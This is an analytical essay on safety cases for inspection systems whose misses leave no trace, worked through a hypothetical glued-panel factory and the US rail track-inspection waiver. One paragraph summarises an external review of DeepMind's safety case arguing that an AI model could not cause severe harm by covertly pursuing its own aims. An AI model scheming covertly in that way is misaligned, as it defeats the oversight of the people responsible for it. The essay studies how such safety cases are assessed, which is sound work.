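The top claim follows from these rows only with a side claim that the calculation counts each film once and uses, for each safeguard, a detection rate measured on the films that reach it. Here that means testing the proof load on films that have already passed the tracer.

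Bloomfield and colleagues treat any claim asserted without justification as an assumption, however obvious it seems. They also suggest looking for doubts by building a counter-case, an argument that the claim is false. An assessor might start the counter-case with a drum that arrives without dye. On the cautious figures, about 13 contaminated panels per million from that drum would remain after the proof load, well above the claimed limit. The claim should therefore include the drum check.

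The software engineer's row also covers the move from the development computer to the line. Paterson and colleagues give the example of a small onboard computer that stores the model's parameters less precisely, which can reduce the model's performance. They would repeat the verification tests on the hardware that will run the model. The factory should likewise repeat its tests on the line's hardware, using its coated panels.

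### Who accepts the remaining risk

Five per million means up to one contaminated panel a year at the factory's present output. The assessor decides whether the argument supports that figure. Someone else has to decide whether the risk is acceptable, preferably someone whose pay doesn't depend on deliveries. That person needs the authority to stop the line and pay for further safeguards.

An escape rate above a fixed limit is unacceptable, even if the factory has done everything it can. Below the limit, the factory should still reduce the risk where the cost is reasonable, a principle known in British safety law as "as low as reasonably practicable".

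For example, adding the water-break test on humid days would take the factory about 670 hours of work a year. If the test detects 95 per cent of the remaining films, it would stop one contaminated panel about every 35 years on the best estimates, but one every two years on the cautious ones. The factory might reasonably decline if a falling panel would only dent a floor, but the cautious figure is a strong argument for adding the test if a panel could kill someone.

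This decision requires more than a list of known weaknesses. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined Google DeepMind's argument that one of its AI models could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own aims. The company had identified several important defeaters itself and still expected its argument to hold in the near future. The reviewers found that the company had neither quantified the risks left by these defeaters nor explained why those risks were acceptable.

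The panel factory could make the same mistake by writing only "some bonds may weaken after shipping." A usable entry would give a range for how many bonds might weaken, the reason for accepting that range, and the name of the person who accepted it. If nobody can estimate the number, the engineers should say so and show how many bonds could weaken before the claim fails. They should also tell the customer, whose building the panels will hang in.

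### The case for refusing the claim

An assessor should refuse the claim if the factory cannot test the proof load on films that the tracer misses, or if the cautious total stays above the limit after every affordable remedy. This applies even if nobody has been hurt, because customers and insurers will treat an approved figure as established, and a wrong figure could stand for years because so few escapes come to light.

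The manufacturer may reply that the people who inspect the panels now might miss more contaminated panels than the camera does. If a worker finds 80 per cent of the visible films and none of the masked ones, 216 contaminated panels per million would escape, about seven times the camera's 29.8, and banning the camera would put more people at risk.

But a worker who finds 98.5 per cent of the visible films, and half of the masked ones by feeling the surface, would let 24.7 per million through. That is fewer than the camera would, even though the camera finds more of the visible films. The manufacturer therefore has to measure what its workers catch, including what they find by touch or by accident.

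Railways have found this difficult. *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* (Thomas and Conrad, 2025) discusses using a human driver as the standard for automatic obstacle detection. Assuming one human error per 1,000 hours would set a demanding standard. But the paper also cites a study in which drivers could avoid only 30 per cent of collisions even in good visibility, because they had so little chance to see the obstacle and stop. A train with automatic detection could outperform those drivers and still hit most of the obstacles in its way.

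Deutsche Bahn, the German railway company, is developing a robot to inspect the undersides of high-speed trains. *Safety Considerations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Train Maintenance* (Walter and Hegemann, 2024) describes a planned "shadow experiment" in which the robot and a worker inspect the same trains over a set period, to show that the new system is at least as safe as the old one. The paper leaves open whether a defect that only the robot finds may compensate for one that only the worker finds. One possible rule would allow this only where the two inspections have equally strict safety requirements.

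A shadow experiment at the panel factory would need prepared panels. Without them, if the camera and the worker both passed a masked film, the result would count as agreement.

The reply about human inspectors is therefore a good argument for allowing the camera, but a poor one for accepting the third version of the claim. An assessor can approve the camera under the second version, keep the ban on gluing in humid air, and refuse the claim about humid days until the evidence is available. If the factory must keep working on humid days, it should say that the camera is probably better than the previous inspection and that nobody has established the absolute risk.

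### What current guidance says about unobservable failures

AMLAS, the method Paterson and colleagues present, produces a safety case whose top claim is that a machine-learning component meets its allocated safety requirements in a defined environment. The method assumes that an earlier analysis of the whole system identified those requirements correctly. The factory's second draft fits this pattern well, but the third goes beyond it. Paterson and colleagues leave system-level testing to other guidance, such as ISO 21448.

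AMLAS also requires engineers to record their assumptions about the conditions of use and to monitor for departures from them. This is useful for masked films, because a gauge can measure humidity even though nothing can detect the miss. But the paper does not explain how to check performance in use when nothing can show whether the component was right, and it lists how to develop suitable monitoring as an open question.

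ISO 21448 covers harm that road vehicles cause because of the limits of their design, even when nothing has broken. It classifies scenarios as known or unknown and as hazardous or harmless, and sets manufacturers the goal of reducing the hazardous ones. A film in humid air is a known hazardous scenario, and a film hidden by some condition nobody has tested is an unknown one. The classification helps engineers decide what to look for, but they can't get an escape rate from it when each miss leaves no trace.

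ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance on AI in road vehicles. According to Thomas and Conrad, it covers inadequate outputs from AI components as well as systematic errors and hardware faults, and gives general advice on designing systems around them. Their own suggestions include pairing a learned component with a conventional checker, combining different learned components, and comparing results with maps. These measures compensate for errors that the second source can detect. In describing the standard, Thomas and Conrad mention no method for errors that neither source can detect. They also say that railway standards have barely begun to cover AI. The software standard EN 50716 mentions AI but gives no guidance on when to use it or how to certify it.

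The Deutsche Bahn project comes closest to the factory's situation. European rail rules allow a company to justify a safety-related change by following an accepted code of practice, comparing the system with a similar one already in use, or estimating the risk explicitly. Walter and Hegemann found no code that covered their system and no comparable system with a long enough record, so they chose to estimate the risk explicitly. They derived requirements for image quality, labelling, testing, synthetic data and monitoring, among other things.

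Some of these would help the factory. Qualified maintenance staff label the images, and they may answer "uncertain" instead of guessing. If synthetic images appear in both training and testing, the team should generate them by different methods, or the model may learn the quirks of one method and score misleadingly well. However, the white paper defines labels as representing true, observable attributes. A masked film has no observable attributes in the image, so the "uncertain" option would not help. The paper does not discuss this case, but it gives only part of the requirements, and Deutsche Bahn had not published the full set.

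*Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* (Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2025), a paper for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium, analyses why safety arguments for autonomous AI systems remain uncertain and proposes extensions to conventional methods. Burton et al. expect the extensions, used together, to go some way towards closing the gap with conventional safety-critical systems. That aim is sensible but too general to help an assessor decide whether 11 broken bonds are enough.

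The EU changed its rules on AI in machinery in the summer of 2026. Under the original AI Act, an AI system that served as a safety component in a machine could be subject to both the act's high-risk requirements and the Machinery Regulation. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that the AI omnibus, an amending law, removed most of this overlap by moving machinery to another section of the act's list of product laws. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes this as a move to a sectoral approach, in which machinery law covers AI in machines.

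| Date | What applies | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The AI omnibus entered into force | EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive | EUROGIP |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | VdA |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act duties for high-risk systems in products or serving as their safety components | VdA |

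Some older guidance says the Machinery Regulation applies from 14 January 2027, but a correction has since changed the date to 20 January 2027, according to IBF Solutions. Member states may not obstruct the sale of machinery that meets the old directive and was on the market before the new date.

The panel camera checks a product and does not protect workers from a machine, so it may not legally be a safety component. The factory should take legal advice on that. In 2024 Walter and Hegemann reported similar uncertainty about whether the AI Act would class their inspection system as high-risk. The omnibus settles which law applies to AI in machinery and when, but it does not set an acceptable rate for misses that nobody can observe, so the factory and its assessor still have to justify that rate themselves.

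### An assessor's checklist

One failure in this table is enough to reject the claim as worded, although narrower wording may still be acceptable.

| Question | Evidence to ask for | Grounds for rejection |
|---|---|---|
| What exactly does the claim cover? | Defect type and size, conditions, escape rate, false-alarm rate | Any of these is missing |
| How does the factory know the true condition of its test items? | Preparation records or destructive tests | The labels come from the images under test |
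| Is the defect really masked? | Blind tests with current models, skilled people and other instruments | The finding rests on one model or is past its review date |
| How large could the masked fraction be? | A range, with measured and judged parts kept separate | The claim holds only at the best estimate |
| Do later safeguards catch what earlier ones miss? | Trials on items that have passed the earlier safeguards | The case multiplies average miss rates without such a trial |
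| What could disable two safeguards at once? | A list of common causes, each with a check and an owner | A plausible common cause has no check |
| Can an item skip a mandatory check? | Attempts to get untested items through | Only a written instruction prevents it |
| Does the case rely on a clean service record? | An estimate of the chance of noticing an escape | The case treats a lack of complaints as a lack of escapes |
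| Is the new inspection better than the old one? | Results for both on the same prepared items | The case assumes a figure for human performance |
| Who accepts each remaining doubt? | Its possible size, the reason for accepting it, a name and a date | Nobody has estimated the risk or taken responsibility for it |
| When does the claim end? | An expiry date and a list of events that would withdraw it | The claim has no end date |

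The assessor should give the reason for a rejection in writing and name the evidence that would change the decision. For the panel factory, the assessor might write, "Glue the 11 panels that passed the camera and the tracer, apply the proof load, and report every bond that survives."

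## Monitoring the claim and deciding whether checks can be reduced

An assessor's approval of the third version of the claim covers the moulds, dye and weather that the engineers tested, and all of these will change. The factory has to notice when the claim stops being true, but at the claimed limit it ships only one contaminated panel a year. If investigators trace 5 per cent of these to a film, as in the earlier example, the first traced failure will take about 20 years. The engineers therefore have to watch for changes that appear sooner.

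### Signals that arrive before a failure

| What to watch | What it can reveal | What it can miss | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humidity at the camera station | Air that masks films | Masking by a cause nobody has tested | Minutes |
| Glow of the reference panels | A weak lamp, a dirty filter or a faulty model | A drum without dye | Up to one shift |
| Inserted panels with thin films | A fall in the detection probability | Trouble with films unlike the inserted ones | One to three weeks |
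| Breaks under the proof load | More films reaching the glue | Bonds that weaken after the test | Five days for one break, months for a trend |
| Failures in service | An escape that someone reports and traces | Most escapes | Months to decades |

The engineers can also use the humidity log to see when the claim is at risk. On the cautious figures, the claim fails if the masked fraction exceeds about 8.5 per cent. If a quarter of the films formed in humid air are masked, which is the top of the engineers' range, the masked fraction would reach that limit when about a third of all films formed in humid air. If films were twice as common on humid days as on dry ones, this would happen when humid days made up only a fifth of production, so the engineers should act before then.

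The supervisor should record how brightly each reference panel glows as well as whether the system rejected it. If a lamp loses a little output every week, the brightness readings will fall long before the system fails to reject a reference panel. The panels contain their own dye, so the factory still needs the check on each drum.

Inserted panels measure the detection probability directly. Suppose workers slip ten panels with thin films into production every week, and four or more misses in a week trigger an alarm. If the tracer and model really detect 89 per cent of such films, the factory will get a false alarm about once a year. If detection falls to 50 per cent, the factory has an 83 per cent chance of noticing in the first week. A fall to 70 per cent would take about three weeks to notice on average.

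The proof-load machine needs inserted defects too, so the factory should send a deliberately weakened pair through it every week. On the best estimates, films cause only about two breaks a year, so roughly one year in seven will pass without any even if everything works. A machine with a faulty load sensor would produce the same record. A high number of breaks is more informative than none. On the cautious figures, the factory should expect about five a year, and ten or more would occur in fewer than 4 per cent of years.

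Failures in service appear last, and tracing their causes takes longer still. A commuter train derailed at Toronto's Union Station on 2 February 2026, and CityNews' *Overreliance on visual inspections may have contributed to GO train derailment* (2026) reported the investigation's findings in September. Across nine consecutive ties, the screws that held the rail were loose, missing or degraded, and the rail had shifted about 3.5 centimetres. Inspectors could not reliably judge the screws' remaining holding strength by eye, and the yearly track geometry measurement was not yet due. The explanation took about seven months even though the failure had stopped trains outside a major station, and a panel that separates in a customer's building may get much less attention.

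### Triggers for restoring a check or withdrawing the claim

The factory should agree on its triggers with the assessor before production starts. Otherwise, the people who have to respond to bad results will also decide whether those results are bad enough to require a response.

| Event | Immediate response |
|---|---|
| Four of ten inserted panels pass in one week | Give every panel a water-break test until a repeat trial succeeds |
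| Humid days approach a fifth of production over three months | Stop gluing panels photographed in humid air |
| The software team releases a new model | Keep the old model on the line until the new one passes the trials |
| A supplier changes the release agent, dye, glue or panel colour | Make no claim for the new panels until the engineers repeat the affected trials |
| Ten pairs break because of films within a year | Withdraw the claim and estimate the defect rate again |
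| Investigators trace one failure in service to a film | Suspend the claim until they know how the panel escaped |
| Investigators trace a second such failure within five years | Withdraw the claim |
| An instrument that measures bond strength becomes practical | Test it on stored panels and compare the result with the claim |

Two traced failures in five years are enough reason to withdraw the claim. Even if escapes were as frequent as the claim allows, and investigators traced 5 per cent of them, the chance of tracing two in that time would be less than 3 per cent.

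An updated model could get much worse at recognising glowing films without visibly affecting its average score, because hardly any production images contain one. The new version usually has a better average, so the update is easy to approve with little scrutiny.

Once a practical instrument can detect the weakness, the main reason for accepting indirect evidence no longer holds, though the claim may still be true. The engineers should use the instrument on bonded pairs that have passed every check. If they find more weak bonds than the claim allows, the factory withdraws the claim. If they find fewer, they can add the results to the safety case as the ground truth it lacked.

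### What the US railroads asked for

After a few years without incidents, someone will propose dropping a check because technology has made it unnecessary. US railroads made such a proposal in April 2025. Federal rules require inspectors to look at most busy track twice a week. Railroads also use track geometry measurement systems, instruments on rail vehicles that measure the distance between the rails, their alignment and their relative height. These systems don't need a learned model, because software can compare each measurement with a limit in the regulations. But the safety question is the same as in the factory: whether a machine that is good at finding some defects can justify fewer inspections by people who also look for others.

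The Association of American Railroads (AAR), the industry's trade body, applied to the Federal Railroad Administration, the US rail safety regulator. In its letter of 5 December, FRA (2025) granted part of the request:

| | AAR's request | FRA's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Visual inspections | Twice a month | Once a week |
| Automated geometry runs | Monthly | At least monthly |
| Response to a severe geometry defect | Within 48 hours | As soon as the railroad receives notice |
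| Response to other geometry defects | Within 72 hours | Within 24 hours of notice |
| Return to full visual inspection | After two consecutive months above a limit | From the next inspection week |

Track belongs to numbered classes, each with its own speed limit. A geometry defect is a condition that would be legal only if the railroad lowered the track's class by at least one, and a severe defect requires lowering it by two or more. If a railroad finds more than 2.0 geometry defects or 0.1 severe defects per 100 miles tested, it must go back to two visual inspections a week until both rates are within the limits.

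FRA added several conditions that a factory could copy. Each automated run needs a record showing whether the instrument was working. Railroads must list every inspection they missed, report any derailment on the affected track within 24 hours, and analyse the cause if the track was to blame. FRA may run its own geometry cars over the same track. The waiver lasts five years, but FRA may pause it even if the railroad has met every condition. A railroad may not lower the speed limit just before a run to reduce the number of conditions that count as defects, then restore it without making repairs.

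The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces New Temporary Waiver Program* (2025) describes the program as a field test with only minor changes to the other inspections. But halving the number of visual inspections is a substantial change for any defect that only a person looks for.

### Why earlier trials did not settle the question

From 2018, FRA approved test programmes at the largest railroads, and an advisory group met 11 times to review them. FRA concluded that automated runs had potential safety benefits. But several railroads never cut visual inspections below the legal minimum, so their results could not show what happens when visual inspections are less frequent. The group gave up in March 2024 without reaching consensus.

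FRA states in its letter that data from a railroad that does not reduce visual inspections cannot show that reducing them is safe. Each railroad therefore has to report how far it has cut them, for example from two inspections a week to an average of 1.2. It should also record why inspectors made extra visits, because a railroad that sends them out in every heatwave may have cut the total much less than its schedule suggests.

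Three commuter railroads already had waivers that allowed weekly visual inspections with quarterly geometry runs, the oldest dating from 1974. FRA handled these separately because commuter railroads have different equipment and operations. BNSF, a large freight railroad, had operated under its own waiver since February 2021, and FRA took the two defect limits from that waiver.

### What the two limits leave out

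Both limits count only geometry defects, which the machine can measure. If fewer inspections leave broken fasteners or decayed ties in the track for longer, neither figure changes until the rails move. The remaining weekly inspections or FRA's own inspectors may find these defects. If they don't, a derailment may reveal them. FRA's geometry cars can show that a railroad's instrument is inaccurate, but they also can't detect broken fasteners or decayed ties until the rails move.

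The monthly reports must also list the defects that people find, which seems to fill the gap. The number of these defects is a poor measure of harm, however. Suppose a certain kind of defect arises at a steady rate, and an inspector has a chance s of finding each one on a visit. If visits are T days apart, a defect stays in the track for an average of

T(1/s − ½) days.

If s is 50 per cent, the average wait is 5.25 days with two visits a week and 10.5 days with one, so trains would run over each defect for twice as long on average. Once the backlog has settled, inspectors would still report the same number of defects each month, because they eventually find every defect that does not cause an accident first.

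A better measure would be how far a defect has developed when someone finds it. FRA already asks for the maximum value and length of each defect, so for some types it could check whether inspectors are finding larger defects than before.

The limits also apply to averages over groups of lines, which each railroad proposes, and the average for a large group can hide a bad line. *CSX-T Moves Forward with ATI Waiver Implementation* (2026), an article by the track workers' union BMWED, reports that CSX put all 40 of its participating subdivisions into one group. In April 2026, before CSX began using the waiver, its machines found 60 geometry defects in 26,730 miles of testing, or 0.22 per 100 miles. If one subdivision accounted for a fortieth of those miles and the others kept their April rate, that subdivision could have about 71 defects per 100 miles before the group's average exceeded 2.0.

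Running the machines more often also lowers the average. If a first run finds four defects on 100 miles of track, the rate is 4.0 per 100 miles. If the railroad repairs them and three more runs over the same track that month find none, the monthly rate falls to 1.0. More runs are good for safety, and the first result should still trigger extra inspections because the railroad has to calculate its figures by the Saturday after a run. But FRA checks compliance with a monthly average, which would show no breach.

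FRA was right to reject the proposal to wait two months before restoring inspections. Its triggers respond quickly when track geometry worsens, but the design has no numerical trigger for the defects that inspectors now have fewer chances to find.

### The arguments for and against fewer visits

The railroads argue that the machines find defects earlier, that fewer visits mean fewer injuries to inspectors, and that inspectors could spend more time on riskier track. In an opinion column in FreightWaves, AAR's spokesman Ted Greener claims that automated inspection has cut geometry defects by 90 per cent in some cases. A cut of that size would improve safety, but the improvement would come from running the machines and repairing what they find. It doesn't show what happens to other defects when people visit less often.

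A federal appeals court ruling also helped the railroads. In *BNSF Railway v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2023), the Fifth Circuit held that FRA had acted arbitrarily when it refused to let BNSF extend its waiver to more routes. The court was reviewing the agency's reasons, so the ruling is not evidence that fewer visual inspections are safe.

The union BMWED claims that automated inspection can detect only 26 per cent of all track-related defects and that only a person can detect the other 74 per cent. Elsewhere on the same page, it describes the 74 per cent as a share of the defects that human inspectors identify. These are different quantities, because the second leaves out every geometry defect that inspectors miss. The union does not explain how it calculated either one. It is still right that automated inspection misses some defects a person can detect, since a geometry system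 does not check for a washed-out drain or a cracked joint.

TTD, a federation of transport unions, accepts in its policy statement *Transportation Labor Opposes Rail Industrys Dangerous Push to Weaken Track Inspections* (2025) that the machines detect certain geometry defects better than people do. It wants railroads to use them in addition to the existing visits and points out that no federal rule stops a railroad from running them as often as it likes. This is a strong reply to the 90 per cent figure, because the railroads could get the same reduction without giving up any visits.

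An Amtrak passenger train derailed on BNSF's track in Joplin, Montana, in September 2021, killing three people and injuring 49. According to The Independent's *Rail regulators accused of ignoring safety recommendations after shocking number of accidents*, the NTSB blamed the derailment partly on worn rail and other defects, and found that the inspector had probably missed them because of his workload. Each side can cite this finding. It supports automated runs, because a machine does not get overworked, but it also supports giving inspectors less track to cover on each visit. Halving the number of visits would not reduce each inspector's workload if the railroad also halved the number of inspectors.

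### The first results

Union Pacific began using the waiver on 29 March 2026, and BNSF began using it on its southern lines on 5 April. The union BMWED has published counts from the railroads' filings. It opposes the waiver, but its counts are detailed enough to support some conclusions that it does not draw.

| Railroad and period | Defects found by people | Defects found by machines |
|---|---|---|
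| BNSF, filed with its notice to FRA | 7,142, including 156 geometry defects | 719 |
| Union Pacific, filed with its notice to FRA | 645, including 16 geometry defects | 35 |
| BNSF South, first month | 2,560 | 157 |
| Union Pacific, first month | About 610 | 90 |
| CSX, April, before the waiver | 252, with no geometry defects | 60 |

The union emphasises that people found 16 times as many defects as machines did on BNSF's southern lines, but this is mostly because the two check for different kinds of defect. In the data BNSF filed with its notice, only about 2 per cent of the defects people found involved geometry. If the 719 machine-found defects were all geometry defects, machines found nearly five times as many geometry defects as people did. On CSX, inspectors reported no geometry defects in almost 57,000 miles of visual inspections.

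One of BNSF's figures is less favourable to the machines, which found 10 severe geometry defects while people found at least 42. Inspectors may have reached the defects first because they visit more often. Another possible explanation is that they also examine switches and crossovers, and FRA does not require monthly geometry runs on crossovers. Either explanation would be a reason for caution about reducing visits.

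According to BMWED (2026), AAR has claimed that automated inspections found 200 defects for every one that people found. None of the totals in the table comes close to that ratio. The claim might have been about geometry defects alone, but BNSF's ratio for those was only about five to one.

The same union document reports that BNSF left more than 1,000 miles untested in the first month and Union Pacific more than 100. On untested track, nothing replaces the missing visits, and BMWED says that FRA had to monitor whether the railroads kept up full inspections there. The machines found 90 defects on Union Pacific, whose waiver covers about 2,198 miles of track. If they tested each mile once, the rate was 4.1 defects per 100 miles, about twice the limit of 2.0. To stay within the limit, they would have had to test at least 4,500 miles in total. BMWED does not give the tested mileage, so we can't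 tell from its counts whether the railroad should have restored the second visit.

CSX's April rate of 0.22 was about a ninth of the limit. CSX planned to start using the waiver on 1 July, so this rate is a baseline and provides no evidence about the effect of fewer visits. CSX also declined to collect the optional data that FRA had offered to consider as evidence of earlier repairs, fewer injuries and better efficiency.

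Railroad officials reported that inspectors could not find 33 per cent of the defects that CSX's machines had flagged. These may be false alarms, or the inspectors may have missed real defects. The machines can measure track under the weight of a loaded train, and a rail that moves under load may look normal to an inspector on foot. Counting every unconfirmed defect as a false alarm would treat the less sensitive inspection as correct.

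### Four derailments near Altoona

Norfolk Southern's derailments near Altoona, Pennsylvania, show why the dates alone prove little. Four of its trains derailed there in 2026. The first three derailments were on 6 February, 7 March and 11 August, according to WPSU's *Third train derailment this year near Horseshoe Curve, investigators looking into cause* (2026), and the fourth was on 23 October. Representative John Joyce then asked FRA and the railroad to explain the series, according to the Altoona Mirror's *Joyce wants answers on string of railroad mishaps* (2026).

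Altoona Mirror's *Norfolk Southern* (2026) reports the union's statement that the waiver took effect on that track on 2 August, after two of the derailments and before the other two. It also reports the railroad's reply that it had not reduced visual inspections in the region and was using the machines only as a supplement. If that is right, fewer visual inspections cannot have caused the two later derailments, and by FRA's principle, the line cannot provide evidence that fewer inspections are safe.

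Norfolk Southern had attributed one of the first two derailments to a mechanical fault and the other to the track. These causes came from the railroad's own reports, because FRA normally investigates only the most serious accidents, such as those with a death or serious injury. If a derailment follows a missed visit, the public may depend on the railroad to say so. FRA should have someone other than the railroad check the cause of every track-related derailment under the waiver, at least while there are few enough to afford this.

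### How to test a reduction

Some members of Congress want to end the experiment. The draft *Amendment Offered by Ms. Titus of Nevada* (Titus, 2026) would restore two visual inspections a week on main lines in Class 3 or above. It would also ban any waiver unless its replacement method detects every condition that FRA recognises as unsafe. No single instrument or human inspector could meet that standard. A more reasonable rule would require the railroad to show, for each type of defect, which remaining inspection will find it and how soon.

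A staggered start would also help. BNSF planned to begin on its northern lines on 5 July, three months after its southern lines. During those months, FRA could compare changes on the northern and southern lines, which would remove some of the effect of the season. Choosing at random which lines start first would be better, because a railroad might otherwise begin with its best track.

A manager at the panel factory could make a similar proposal, to cut the five days of damp storage to two. The camera's figures would not change, since storage comes later. Fewer bonds might break under the proof load, because fewer would have weakened by then, and the manager could mistake this for an improvement. The engineers should repeat the 11-bond trial with pairs assigned at random to two or five days of storage. The claim's figure of 76 per cent would still hold only if the two-day group included at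 least 11 weak bonds and the proof load broke them all.
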